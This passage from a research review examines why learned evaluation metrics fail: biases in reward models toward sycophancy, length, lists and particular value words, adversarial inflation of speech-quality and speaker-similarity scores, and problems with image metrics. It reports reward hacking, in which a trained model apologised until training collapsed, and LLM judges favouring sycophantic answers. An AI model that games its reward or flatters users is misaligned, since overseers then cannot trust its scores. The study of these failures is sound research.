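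Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data. That is possible, but the underlying language model could also contribute. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are general-purpose models, were prompted to act as judges, they chose the sycophantic response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half for people. These models had not gone through the same reward-model training, so the pairs used in that training cannot be the only source of such preferences.

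To try to correct the bias, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. In every new pair, the response with the feature was the worse one, so the models learned to penalise the feature even where people liked it. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed, so the benchmark would not have revealed the original bias or the overcorrection.

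Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot against the repaired models, so it is unclear whether the repair would still work under optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model being trained with it kept apologising until the training collapsed. As with the hotel text, one kind of phrase earned a high score regardless of the question. The paper traces the apologies to the reward model's training but does not describe retraining it without them.

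### What the underlying model contributes

A search over single-word answers shows the underlying model's influence more clearly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary of Google's Gemma models has about 256,000 tokens, and that of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000. Unlike the searches for hub texts, this search covers every possible one-token answer.

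One developer built reward models on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama version to "freedom". Some words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers. The researchers suspect these words appear disproportionately often in rejected responses about harmful subjects, which would be a distribution bias, but they did not check this by retraining.

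They also found that more common words tended to get higher scores in seven to ten of the ten models, depending on the wording of the question. However, common words are also more often positive. After the researchers allowed for that, the effect remained significant in only two models when the question asked for the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suspect that the effect comes from the pre-trained model, which learned to assign common words a high probability. The reward formula does not include this probability, so if they are right, the effect must pass through the model's internal representations. The finding makes Yan and colleagues' idea about frequent texts somewhat more plausible in general, but it concerns single words and is only a correlation.

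The group's next study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), varied the underlying model. It used word lists from psychology for two kinds of value, "agency", which covers individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and "communion", which covers relationships ("love", "family"). Among ten existing reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher.

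The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with the same preference pairs and settings, and the same gap appeared. It was widest early in training, narrowed for about a third of the run and then stayed roughly constant. They repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset had little effect, but more pairs narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 removed most of it. A similar gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma remained even with that much data.

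The preference pairs were identical, so they cannot explain the difference. Before preference training, the original Llama and Gemma models assign probabilities to these words that differ in the same way. The training method may have helped preserve the difference. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which updates a model through a small number of added parameters, and full training might have erased more of what the model had learned earlier.

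The experiment shows that a reward model can keep a preference that did not come from its human ratings. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected something similar when COMET still penalized wrong numbers too lightly after retraining, but they did not replace its encoder. The preference for "freedom" over "love" is not in itself an exploitable weakness, since the question has no correct answer.

### Speech scores

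Speech researchers often use neural networks to judge recordings. DNSMOS predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality, on a scale up to 5. Like a reference-free translation metric, it doesn't need a clean version for comparison. A speaker-similarity score checks whether two recordings contain the same voice by converting each into a vector and taking the cosine between the two vectors.

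Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, describe an entry in a competition to extract one person's speech from a noisy conversation. They became suspicious when other entries scored above 3.5 on DNSMOS, because clean studio recordings score only about 3.2. To see how far the scores could be pushed, they took their system's finished recordings and added a faint signal to each one, limited to 1 per cent of the maximum amplitude. Over 200 steps, they adjusted this signal to reduce

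loss = change in the sound's spectrum + (5 − DNSMOS)² + (1 − speaker similarity)

| Scores under attack | DNSMOS, overall quality | DNSMOS, second quality score | Speaker similarity | Error rate of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| DNSMOS only | 4.18 | 3.33 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| English speaker similarity only | 2.80 | 3.33 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| DNSMOS and both speaker models | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

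Klement and colleagues describe the added signal as barely perceptible. The altered recordings outscored clean speech, though they were no easier to transcribe. The attack affected only the scores it targeted. A second DNSMOS score stayed at 3.33 throughout, and attacking the similarity model for English left the Chinese model's score at about 0.5. A developer could therefore detect this kind of gaming with a score that the attack did not target.

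The attack requires access to a metric's internal calculations, and an ordinary system might never produce the kind of signal it creates. The researchers also trained their system partly on speaker similarity and DNSMOS, which is closer to normal practice. This raised speaker similarity from 0.47, the score of a version trained without the two metrics, to 0.55, but did not improve DNSMOS. The researchers listened to a few examples and heard no real difference in the voices. When they optimized more strongly for speaker similarity, the system produced noises resembling the target speaker when nobody was talking.

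None of this identifies a cause, because nobody retrained DNSMOS on different ratings or rebuilt it with another design. Its training data presumably lacked unnatural signals of this kind, just as BLEURT's training data lacked some cases. But small, carefully chosen changes can mislead many neural networks, so this similarity is only weak evidence that gaps in the training data are the cause.

### Image scores

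The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception converts every image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. If the vectors of the two sets have the means m₁ and m₂ and the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, then

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower score is better, but two sets with equal means and covariances get a perfect score of 0 even if their images look quite different. The choice of network is also a problem. Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its vectors mostly describe what distinguishes those classes.

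In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They selected generated images so that Inception's top predicted classes were distributed as they were for real images. FID improved substantially, although the selection did not improve any individual image. They also discuss Projected FastGAN, a generator trained against a second network that judged its images using features learned from ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to that of the leading generator, StyleGAN2, but people judged its images to be worse. The selection experiment is good evidence that matching class frequencies improves FID. Because it changed only which images were scored, it is less direct evidence that ImageNet's classes are the cause than retraining Inception would provide.

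Newer evaluations often replace Inception with networks such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without class labels. Many also replace FID with separate scores for realism and variety. A generated image typically counts as realistic if it is closer to some real image than that real image's k-th nearest real neighbour is. Like CLIPScore, such scores are vulnerable to hubs.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, show that having many dimensions does not by itself produce hubs. They drew 20,000 points from a normal distribution in 32 dimensions and found strong hubs near the centre. When they spread the points evenly over the surface of a sphere in the same number of dimensions, the hubs disappeared. They attribute hubs to uneven density, because the nearest neighbours of points in sparse regions tend to lie in denser ones. The geometry of the embedding space and the distribution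 of the data are therefore not fully separate explanations.

Their remedy leaves the network alone and changes the distances. If mᵢ is the average distance from point i to its nearest neighbours, and m is the average of these values over all points, then

new distance = old distance × m / √(mᵢ × mⱼ)

Repeating this step pushes points in crowded regions away from the rest until all points are about equally far from their neighbours. The method does this for the real images first, then rescales each generated image separately and discards any that do not fit among the real ones.

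With the correction, a leading realism score passed 23 of 30 artificial benchmark tests, up from 18, and a leading variety score passed 22, up from 18. On generated ImageNet pictures represented as DINOv3 vectors, the realism score's correlation with how often people mistook generated images for real ones rose from 0.67 to 0.82. The correction also made the variety score respond correctly to guidance, a common setting that makes generated images more realistic but less varied. When the researchers turned guidance on, the original score rose from 0.64 to 0.83, whereas the corrected score fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

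The correction did not change the network or the images, so these failures came at least partly from the scoring rule. Salvy and colleagues did not train a generator against the corrected scores. The correction does not apply to FID, which does not use nearest neighbours.

### Which causes researchers have tested

The table separates causes that somebody tested by changing them from those that rest on a resemblance.

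| Weakness | Evidence for training data | Evidence for the underlying model or the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over-optimisation | Intervention: more comparisons raise the peak | Intervention: larger reward models also raise it |
| Reward for length | Intervention: balanced pairs remove it on two of three datasets | Not tested |
| Reward for bold type and lists | Intervention: a few hundred pairs create it | Resemblance: Llama 3 already used these formats often |
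| Reward for jargon and vagueness | Intervention for the repair, resemblance for the origin | Not tested |
| Reward for sycophancy | Resemblance; the attempted repair made miscalibration worse | Resemblance: prompted judges also favour it |
| Reward for agency or communion words | Intervention: more pairs narrow the gap | Intervention: exchanging the underlying model creates the gap |
| Inflated speech scores | Resemblance | Not tested |
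| FID and ImageNet classes | Indirect: matching class frequencies lowers FID | Follows from the formula: it compares only means and covariances |
| Hubs in image scores | Intervention on artificial points: even density removes hubs | Intervention: rescaling distances corrects the scores |

Distribution bias in the ratings clearly occurs outside translation too. Changing the preference pairs created or removed biases in reward models, and Zhang and colleagues then used the biased models as training targets. The evidence for the second cause, the way metrics are built, is more mixed. Rescaling the distances in image scores does test a scoring rule. But nearly all the reward models turn text into a score in the same way, so the experiments on them provide little evidence about the metric paradigm. Christian and colleagues varied the underlying language model instead.

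That exchange is also hard to attribute to either biased training data or the way the metric is built. Choosing Llama or Gemma is a design decision for someone who builds a reward model. But the two models may differ in their preferences because their developers trained them on different text, and then the cause is again a distribution bias, in a much larger and less accessible dataset. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, architecture and later tuning. Separating these explanations would require two language models with the same architecture, pre-trained on different text and then fitted to the same preference pairs.
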